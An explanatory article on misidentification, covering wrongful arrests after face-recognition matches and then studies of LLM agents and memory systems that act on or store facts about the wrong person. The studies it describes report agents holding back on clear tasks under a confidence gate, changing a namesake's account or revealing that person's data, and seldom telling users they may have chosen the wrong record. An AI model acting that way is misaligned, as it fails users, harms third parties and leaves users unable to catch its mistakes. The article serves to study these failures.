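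Programs this accurate can work with thresholds far stricter than one in a million. With 12 million people in the gallery, keeping false positives to 1% of searches would require a false match rate of about one in 1.2 billion, again assuming independence. Large searches can therefore work, but as the 63% figure shows, they need a much stricter threshold than unlocking a phone does.

But these results depend on the photos. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes NIST's main collection at the time as 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photos of 12.3 million people. A later edition, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, also covers profile views, webcam photos and "wild" images, which are closer to what police often have. And if an investigator reads a ranked list made without a threshold, the software's low false positive rate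 doesn't protect against misidentification, because the list will contain faces whether or not the culprit is in the gallery.

### Angela Lipps and the photo on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating several bank frauds. Surveillance video showed a woman using a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars, according to police files obtained by the local broadcaster WDAY News.

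Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo had a similar case. They ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a search service with billions of photos copied from the internet. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, a CNN report by Sottile, quotes West Fargo police as saying the service found a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps". Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, lived in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away.

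West Fargo passed this result to Fargo, where detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also used the surveillance photos. That mattered because the photo on a fake ID doesn't have to show the person using it, as Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, points out in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

The software may therefore have been right. If the card carried a photo of Lipps, Clearview matched her face correctly, and the detectives mistook her for the woman holding it. If the card showed someone else, the search picked a lookalike. The public accounts don't show which happened.

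The Fargo detective then looked at Lipps's social media accounts and her driving licence photo. He wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect, based on her facial features, body type, and hairstyle and colour. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps says in her lawsuit that her build, facial features and tattoos differ from those of the woman on the video. Her lawyers said in a news release that they had seen no sign that police checked whether she had been in North Dakota at the time.

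A judge signed the warrant on 1 July, and police arrested her on 14 July while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail. The face search may not account for all of that time, because Tennessee was also handling alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. After her transfer to North Dakota she couldn't pay the $100,000 bond, so she stayed in jail there too.

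Her defence cleared her with bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee when the thefts took place. The court dismissed the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day, 163 days after her arrest. By then she had lost her home and her car.

### When a match is "only a lead"

Police forces and the companies that sell face searches usually respond to such cases by saying that a match is only a lead, which officers must confirm by other means. This rule is sensible, and the West Fargo police seem to have followed it. They had the same search result but charged nobody because they didn't have enough evidence.

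Zibolski told CNN that Fargo's detectives had also taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI". In the steps on record, detectives compared Lipps's appearance with the suspect's, which is a weak check on a face search. The search selects people because they look like the person in the probe image, so an innocent person it selects will often look like the suspect to a detective too.

Dillon's case shows the same problem with a witness. This account comes from his complaint, which no court has yet tested at trial. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a young girl to leave with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage off a computer screen, and the Jacksonville sheriff's office reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Police then showed the restaurant's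 manager Dillon's photo with five others, and she was "100%" sure he was the man.

The five other photos showed people who resembled Dillon, not the man in the footage. If Dillon was in the line-up because he looked like the culprit, he probably matched the manager's memory best of the six. The ACLU argues that her choice only repeated the software's error.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a face search produces 300 suspects, of whom 100 are guilty, the same one in three as above. Witnesses identify 80% of the guilty suspects and, because the innocent ones are lookalikes, 60% of those too. They therefore identify 80 guilty people and 120 innocent ones, so a suspect identified by a witness is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. If the innocent suspects had come from a source that didn't select for looks, witnesses might identify only 10% of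 them, or 20 people. Then 80 of the 100 people identified would be guilty.

The Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that face search results are "strictly investigative leads". The policy didn't specify what counted as confirmation, so an officer could believe a line-up was enough. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a line-up, according to the complaint.

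Police also had evidence unrelated to appearance that suggested Dillon was the wrong person. The manager had described the man as a regular customer, and licence plate readers had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date. The complaint says the officer left both facts out of his warrant application. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges that October.

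An investigation by the same sheriff's office led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson, whom software linked to the sale of a stolen car with a reported score of 85%. *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* (Oladeji, 2026) reports that Richardson spent nearly three months in jail, although records showed that he had been at work about 400 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office says that face recognition was only one factor in the investigation.

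In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling leaves open how much corroboration a line-up or a detective's own comparison provides.

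The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photos. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police run and how many lead to a correct arrest.

### Correcting the match

Lipps's bank records, Richardson's work records and Osorio's proof that he wasn't at the bank all came from outside the face search. Running the search again would not have helped them, since the same probe and gallery would normally give the same ranking. As with databases of researchers, the second source was useful because it didn't share the first one's mistake; bank records, for example, show where a card was used regardless of what its owner looks like.

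A search can produce different candidates if police change the probe photo. In March 2026, Fargo police finally sent the surveillance photos to a state centre with trained staff, which returned other potential suspects. The department also banned the use of other forces' face searches and began reviewing its own searches every month. Its interim chief has since told the television network A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete".

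The court dismissed the charges against Lipps, but prosecutors can file them again, and in March the police still described the case as open. She sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. By 2 December, Fargo had asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

Dropping a charge doesn't change the gallery either. Dillon's lawyers believe his photos are still in the database that produced the false match, and that he has no way to remove them. If so, the software will compare his face with the probe in every new search, and the next investigator may see a high score with no note that an earlier match was wrong.

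## Software agents that act on or remember the wrong person

A software agent is a language model that can call other programs, known as *tools*, to send an email, cancel a booking or change a customer's record. It can find a match and act on it without a person checking first, whereas a police face search produces a list and a person decides whether to make an arrest. Many agents also keep notes on the people they deal with, so a mistake about who someone is can affect what the agent does weeks later.

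### The right tool and the wrong Alex

Suppose a user's address book has separate entries for two people named Alex. When the user writes "email Alex about the launch", the agent has to choose both a tool and a recipient. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) scores these two choices separately. An agent that picks the email tool but writes to the wrong Alex has made a binding error.

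The researchers wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and lists of software bugs. They ran five models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta on every task with each of six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four of the methods required the agent to act, while the other two let it ask a question or hold back instead.

The simpler method, a *confidence gate*, lets the agent act only if the best candidate's score is above a threshold τ and beats the runner-up's by more than a margin δ. If τ is 0.7 and δ is 0.2, and Alex Chen scores 0.85 while Alex Kumar scores 0.80, the agent has to ask, because the lead is only 0.05. In the experiment, the models made this comparison by following written instructions, without calculating exact scores. The stricter method also makes the agent record its evidence for each choice.

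| Method | Right entity | Wrong entity | Asked or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Showing only tools related to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Showing only tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Retrieving candidate entities first | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% |

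No agent chose the wrong tool in any run, so all six methods would have scored perfectly on a test of tool choice alone.

Babu and Indukuri report that the two gates asked no needless questions, but they counted a question as needless only if it came up in a task they had labelled unambiguous. Their figures imply that only five of the 60 tasks, or 8.3% of the runs, had no single right answer, yet the confidence gate made the agent hold back in 68.3% of runs. In about 60% of runs, then, the agent held back even though the available information pointed to one target. Agents that acted directly often found that target, which is why the success rate fell from 74% to 31.7%.

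The 24 to 26% rate of wrong-entity actions is also not an estimate of how often agents err in offices. On the five tasks without a right answer, any action counted as an error, and the first four methods gave the agent no real option to ask. The direct method also failed every time on eight tasks in which the right calendar event depended on timing or context. It typically moved an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. By the published rates, these 13 tasks produced five-sixths of the direct method's errors. The method erred 20% of the time when people or objects merely shared a name, and never with similar customer accounts or different versions of a document.

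### A second customer the agent can't see

In those tasks, the agent had all the candidates in its input, but an agent working for an airline or a shop usually sees only what a search returns. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations fit. The table shows how often agents went ahead, averaged over all the tasks. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

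| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, when only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Acting is right in the first row and premature in all the others. The earlier agents were much more likely to stop when they saw both records than when they saw one record and a count of two. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked, so they had the information but didn't use it.

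An agent could have opened the second record with one more search. Agents that did so rarely acted, while about three-quarters of the other runs ended in an action. The agents chose whether to look, so this comparison doesn't prove that looking kept them from acting. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, it opened the second record in over 90% of runs instead of under 10%, and it acted in fewer than 5%. The newest models always opened the second record when the count indicated that there was one. When nothing indicated a second record, they acted about as often as when only one existed.

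To see what harm this could do, Zhao and colleagues adapted tau-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. One of its tools looks up a customer by name and postcode and returns the first match. No two customers in the original test share both, so the researchers added a namesake with the same postcode to 87 tasks. They ran these tasks with 12 of the 36 earlier agents and one further model, Qwen3.5-9B. This gave 1,131 conversations for each combination of lookup version and customer order.

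When the lookup first returned another customer with the same name, agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in 23% of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. This is a merge error, because the agent treats two people as one customer. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 tasks, made the same mistake in about one conversation in five.

The researchers then compared this lookup with three others, using simulated customers who could give their street address if asked. The figures are averages over both orders unless marked otherwise in the table.

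| Lookup | Wrong account changed | Namesake's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake exists | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match only, namesake first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No match until the customer gives the right street | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

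Showing every match prevented most of the wrong changes but created a privacy problem, because agents often read both customers' profiles to tell them apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. Partly hiding the house numbers helped, but agents then revealed the namesake's street by asking which of two addresses was right, in 64% of the conversations where this could happen.

In the last version, the shop's computer compares the street with its records and shows the agent no accounts until one matches. The two zeros follow from this design, provided that customers tell the truth. The experiment also found that the agent completed no fewer tasks with the check. However, the check included a hint about which detail to ask for, so the result doesn't separate the effect of that hint from the effect of withholding the accounts.

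The experiment shows what agents do when a lookup leaves someone out, but not how often this happens with real lookups. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the general-purpose tools that cap their results, about two in five don't indicate that more exist. But nearly all of those allow at least ten results, so two people with the same name would both appear. Of the four tools that clearly return only the first match, three belong to benchmarks.

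### Merging names when a memory is stored

An agent with a memory has to identify people before anyone asks it to do anything. It takes in months of conversation, too much to reread for each question, so many systems sort facts by person as they arrive.

Hindsight, which Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hindsight is 20/20*, assigns each mention m to the existing entity e with the highest score:

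score(m, e) = α · name(m, e) + β · company(m, e) + γ · time(m, e)

Here "name" measures how similar the spellings are, "company" measures how much the other names appearing alongside each mention overlap, and "time" measures how close together the mentions are. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for matching names, 0.3 for shared acquaintances and 0.2 for closeness in time, and the memory already has an entry for a client called Michael Jordan, who came up yesterday. The user now mentions a dentist of the same name. The names match perfectly (1), the two men have no acquaintances in common (0), and the mentions are close in time (0.9), so the client's entry scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.68. Entries with different names will probably score less. The published formula has no minimum score, so the dentist must go into an existing entry, probably the client's,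 just as a ranked list of faces always has someone first.

The mistake then spreads, because Hindsight links all memories that mention the same entity and a language model summarises them in a profile. The client's profile may therefore come to include a dental appointment. But the system also keeps the text of each memory separately and rewrites the profile when the facts behind it change. Someone who knew which links were wrong could correct them and have the profile rewritten.

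*H-MEM* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It standardises the spelling of a name, then merges it into an existing entry only if the two match exactly and have compatible types. Otherwise it creates a new entry. This rule would still merge the client and the dentist, since both are people called Michael Jordan, and it would create a separate entry for an alias as different as Savyasācī is from Arjuna.

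Builders accept these risks because grouping facts by entity helps an agent find them. On LoCoMo, a test with questions about very long simulated conversations, H-Mem answered 92.0% of questions correctly, compared with 87.9% without its network of entities. Hindsight scored 89.6%. These scores cover every kind of question, and LoCoMo was not designed to include people with easily confused names, so a system could score well and still merge the records of two such people.

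*VMSA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few counts of such errors. It describes an agent that answers questions about long videos. A vision-language model describes every person and object in each short segment, and the system then merges descriptions that seem to refer to the same person or object. It merges very similar descriptions automatically and has the model check the less certain groups. In one collection of 263 videos, this reduced 587,736 descriptions to 36,482 records. The system keeps the original descriptions so that a larger model can review the result and separate or rejoin them.

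In the audit, Claude Sonnet 5 found that about 0.2% of the records in two collections combined different entities, and that 0.6 to 0.7% were cases of one entity with more than one record. These low rates include only the errors that Claude detected. The model has to compare two records to notice that they describe the same man, and it may miss the match if they mention different clothes. People who checked the merges in GPTKB 2.0 by hand found that 2 to 9% were wrong. Databases and videos pose different tasks, and the rates count different things, but the gap is a reason to have people check the video records too.

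### Keeping the events and deciding later

Since a wrong merge is harder to undo than a split, a system could avoid merging altogether until it has to answer a question. Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, built a memory of this kind for sales staff. It keeps a log of past conversations to which it only ever adds. From the log it builds entries for companies and people, but it never combines two names. If two names are easy to confuse, it links them as similar, using this score:

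score = 0.6 × (words in common / distinct words in both names) + 0.4 × (similarity of the names' embeddings)

"Zephyron Cloud Solutions" and "Zephyron Cloud Systems" share two of their four distinct words. If their embeddings have a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.66. When a score is above the threshold, the system links the two companies as a warning to the agent, but still records the $5.1 billion in revenue under the first and the $18 million under the second. When a company's revenue changes, the system keeps the old figure and marks it as expired.

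When someone asks a question, the agent searches the memory in up to eight rounds and works out which entities could be meant. The next step depends on how many remain:

- If two or more remain, it asks which one the user means.
- If none remains, or the one that remains has no current value for the fact in question, it declines to answer.
- If one remains and has a current value, it gives that value, and mentions the earlier one if it has changed.

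A separate program checks that the agent has looked for similar names before it answers a question that doesn't give a full name.

Ahuja and colleagues compared DISCERN with eight other systems on 310 questions about invented companies. The table includes two of the stronger ones. One extracts facts and summaries and retrieves the ten most similar of each, and the other searches the stored conversations several times before answering.

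| Kind of question | Questions | DISCERN | Extracted facts | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that never changed | 84 | 92.9% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| The latest value of a fact | 40 | 90.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| A fact about one of two similarly named companies | 71 | 81.7% | 87.3% | 90.1% |
| Unclear which company the user means | 15 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| No answer in the memory | 100 | 91.0% | 71.0% | 62.0% |

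The researchers emphasise an average that gives the first four kinds of question equal weight, so the 15 unclear questions count as much as the 84 easy ones. On that average, DISCERN scores 86.1% and the system with extracted facts scores 80.6%. But DISCERN answered fewer of the 210 questions of these kinds correctly, about 184 compared with 189. By number of correct answers, it leads only when the 100 questions that have no answer are included, with about 275 out of 310 compared with 260.

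Its advantage is therefore in recognising when not to answer. On the 71 questions that most directly test whether a system mixes up two companies, it did worse than both of the others, which is weak support for the idea that a memory keeps facts apart better if it never merges names. The researchers' further experiments varied how the agent searches the memory, not whether the memory merges names. The agent answered a third of the questions correctly with one or two rounds of searching and 89% with eight, so much of the benefit comes from the searching.

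Nobody has tested Hindsight, H-Mem and DISCERN side by side, and scores from different papers can't replace such a test. For example, the memory system Mem0 scored 66% on LoCoMo in one test by Yu and colleagues but 14% in one by Ahuja and colleagues, who used a different language model, different judges and a different way of averaging.

The systems also differ in when they do their work. A system that merges names when it stores them does much of its work in advance, and H-Mem uses more tokens than many of its rivals to build its memory. DISCERN also builds entries in advance, but it then averages 5.7 tool calls and 7.6 seconds per question. When it is unclear which company the user means, the average rises to 8.5 calls. That delay seems acceptable before an agent changes an account, but would be annoying in ordinary conversation.

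### Whose voice is it?

A memory can also be wrong because the agent misidentified the speaker. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but ended up involving others. It points out that the standard chat format has a single role for human input, called "user", and that an assistant can mistake someone else's words for its owner's. If a dinner guest mentions a nut allergy, for example, the assistant might add it to the owner's profile.

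MSU-Bench, a test by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), has 2,300 multiple-choice questions about recorded conversations between several people. The wrong options show what kind of mistake a model has made, because one gives information that belongs to another speaker, one is invented, and one is that the answer is unknown. The researchers tested nine models and analysed the errors of three. The table covers the harder questions, about matters such as the speakers' roles and who is answering whom.

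| Model | Correct | Wrong speaker, share of errors | "Unknown", share of errors | Wrong speaker, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 38% | 18% | 40% | about 11% |
| MiMoAudio | 64% | 53% | 9% | about 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 67% | 3% | about 11% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that stronger models' errors shift from "unknown" to the wrong speaker. But the last column, calculated from the others, shows that Gemini chose the wrong speaker about as often as Qwen3-Omni did and made far fewer errors of other kinds. This column is only approximate because the published shares don't add up to 100%. The shift still matters because users can recognize "unknown" as a failure, but the wrong speaker's opinion looks like any other answer.

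On these harder questions, Gemini was right 76% of the time when the question identified the speaker only by a time in the recording, and 92% when the question combined several clues, such as a time and a quotation. Gemini models helped write the questions, which may have favoured Gemini, although people checked and revised every one.

An assistant that keeps notes on meetings has to recognise the same people next week as well. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, show that the usual way of scoring transcripts doesn't test this. A common score counts the substituted, missing and extra words (S, D and I) after matching the system's labels, such as "speaker 1", to the real people:

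error rate = (S + D + I) / number of words spoken

The usual version uses the best match between labels and people for each recording separately. Vispute and colleagues also calculated a stricter version, in which each label must refer to the same person in every recording.

Suppose Ann and Ben each say 100 words in each of two meetings, and the system transcribes them all correctly. It labels Ben "speaker 2" both times, but Ann is "speaker 1" in the first meeting and "speaker 3" in the second. The usual error rate is zero. In the stricter version, Ann can have only one label, so her 100 words in the second meeting count as missing and the 100 words from "speaker 3" count as extra. That makes 200 errors in 400 words, or 50%.

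The researchers tested eight systems on 129 office meetings, the same meetings with added noise, and two long dinner parties split into pieces of about five minutes. The table shows five of the systems, with error rates averaged over the three conditions.

| System | Error rate, labels matched per recording | Error rate, same labels throughout | Identities created for the 12 people in the meetings | The same, with noise |
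|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 46.9% | 47.1% | 14 | 21 |
| ElevenLabs | 40.5% | 54.8% | 14–16 | 23–28 |
| SE-DiCoW | 41.9% | 55.2% | 24 | 32 |
| PyannoteAI | 49.6% | 59.8% | 75 | 101 |
| OpenAI | 60.8% | 72.5% | 71 | 124 |

All the error rates are high, partly because the systems had only a single distant microphone and people often talked over each other. ElevenLabs made the fewest errors within single recordings, but ThyVoice made the fewest when the labels had to stay consistent across all of them.

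Vispute and colleagues work for Foyer, the company behind ThyVoice. Their result depends heavily on the two dinner parties, where ElevenLabs' error rate rose from 44% to 74%. In the meetings without added noise, ThyVoice's rate was 34.9% and ElevenLabs' was 36.1%, while SE-DiCoW, an academic system, did better, at 32.2%. The other systems relied on PyannoteAI's service to recognise returning voices, so the comparison doesn't show how well any voice recognition of their own would work.

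An experiment on 20 of the meetings gives more general evidence about the cause of these errors. The systems recognise people by storing a description of each voice, called a *voiceprint*. When ThyVoice built its voiceprints only from speech by one person at a time, the error rate across meetings was 41.4%. When it also used overlapping speech, the rate rose to 67.8%, although the error rate within single meetings hardly changed. A voiceprint that mixes two voices seems to cause the same problem as a video tracker's stored appearance that mixes two players.

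With its normal settings, ThyVoice first tries to separate overlapping voices and discards the parts it can't assign with confidence. It recognises a known speaker at a similarity of 0.5 or above, but adds new audio to that person's voiceprint only at 0.7 or above. A match below 0.7 can therefore put one passage under the wrong name without making later matches worse.

### Before a step that can't be undone

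A wrong name in a transcript can be corrected later, but an airline may not be able to restore a cancelled reservation. Zhao and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. An agent that cancels Sophia Silva's reservation assumes that only one reservation fits. It may cancel if it has seen that this is true or if the user has settled the matter. It may also cancel while still in doubt, if it tells the user about the doubt while the cancellation can be reversed.

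The first condition depends on what the tools return, and better instructions can't replace it. Zhao and colleagues prove this. Let p₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking anything when one record fits, and p₂ the same probability when two fit. The agent's next step can depend only on its instructions and what it has observed so far. If every lookup returns the same results in both cases, every step has the same probabilities in both, so p₁ = p₂. If the results differ slightly, the gap between p₁ and p₂ is at most the *total variation distance* between what the agent observes in the two cases, which is the largest difference between the cases in the probability of any set of observations.

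When a search returns only the first match, the agent can't tell whether there are others, so a warning in its instructions must reduce right and wrong actions equally. In experiments that support this, researchers told agents to do only what the user's words authorised. When the search showed that there were two matches, this instruction reduced premature actions from 54% to 9%. When the search returned only the first match, the instruction made most agents more hesitant, but hardly any more so with two records than with one.

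The sign of a second record also has to appear where the agent will notice it. The newest models went ahead in 3 to 14% of runs when the search result included a note, and in 38 to 81% when the only sign was a statement in the tool's description that it returns the first match.

Asking the user helps only if the answer can distinguish the candidates. Two-thirds of the shop's simulated customers could originally give only a name and a postcode, both of which their namesakes shared. The two newest models tested there made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning whose account it was. Ten of those changes followed an answer that couldn't identify the right account, and none followed an answer that did.

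Users can also be wrong. When the request added that there was only one reservation, 18 of the earlier agents went ahead in 78% of runs, compared with 65% without that claim, even though the search showed a count of two. They were more careful when the claim was about the record they were about to change. When a user asked them to delete a folder and said it was empty, most agents stopped after seeing a count of one file. This may be because agents check what a user says about the record they are about to change but trust claims about other records.

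Even when an action can be reversed, the agent also has to tell the user that it may have chosen the wrong record. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a tool for restoring what they had deleted or cancelled. Some of the more cautious agents then acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two records, 11 told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs.

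The shop's computer makes the comparison in the street check, so the check doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything. But it relies on a detail that the customer knows and the namesake doesn't share, so the shop would need a different question for two namesakes in one building. The check also lets in anyone who knows the address, so the shop still has to verify that the person asking is the customer.
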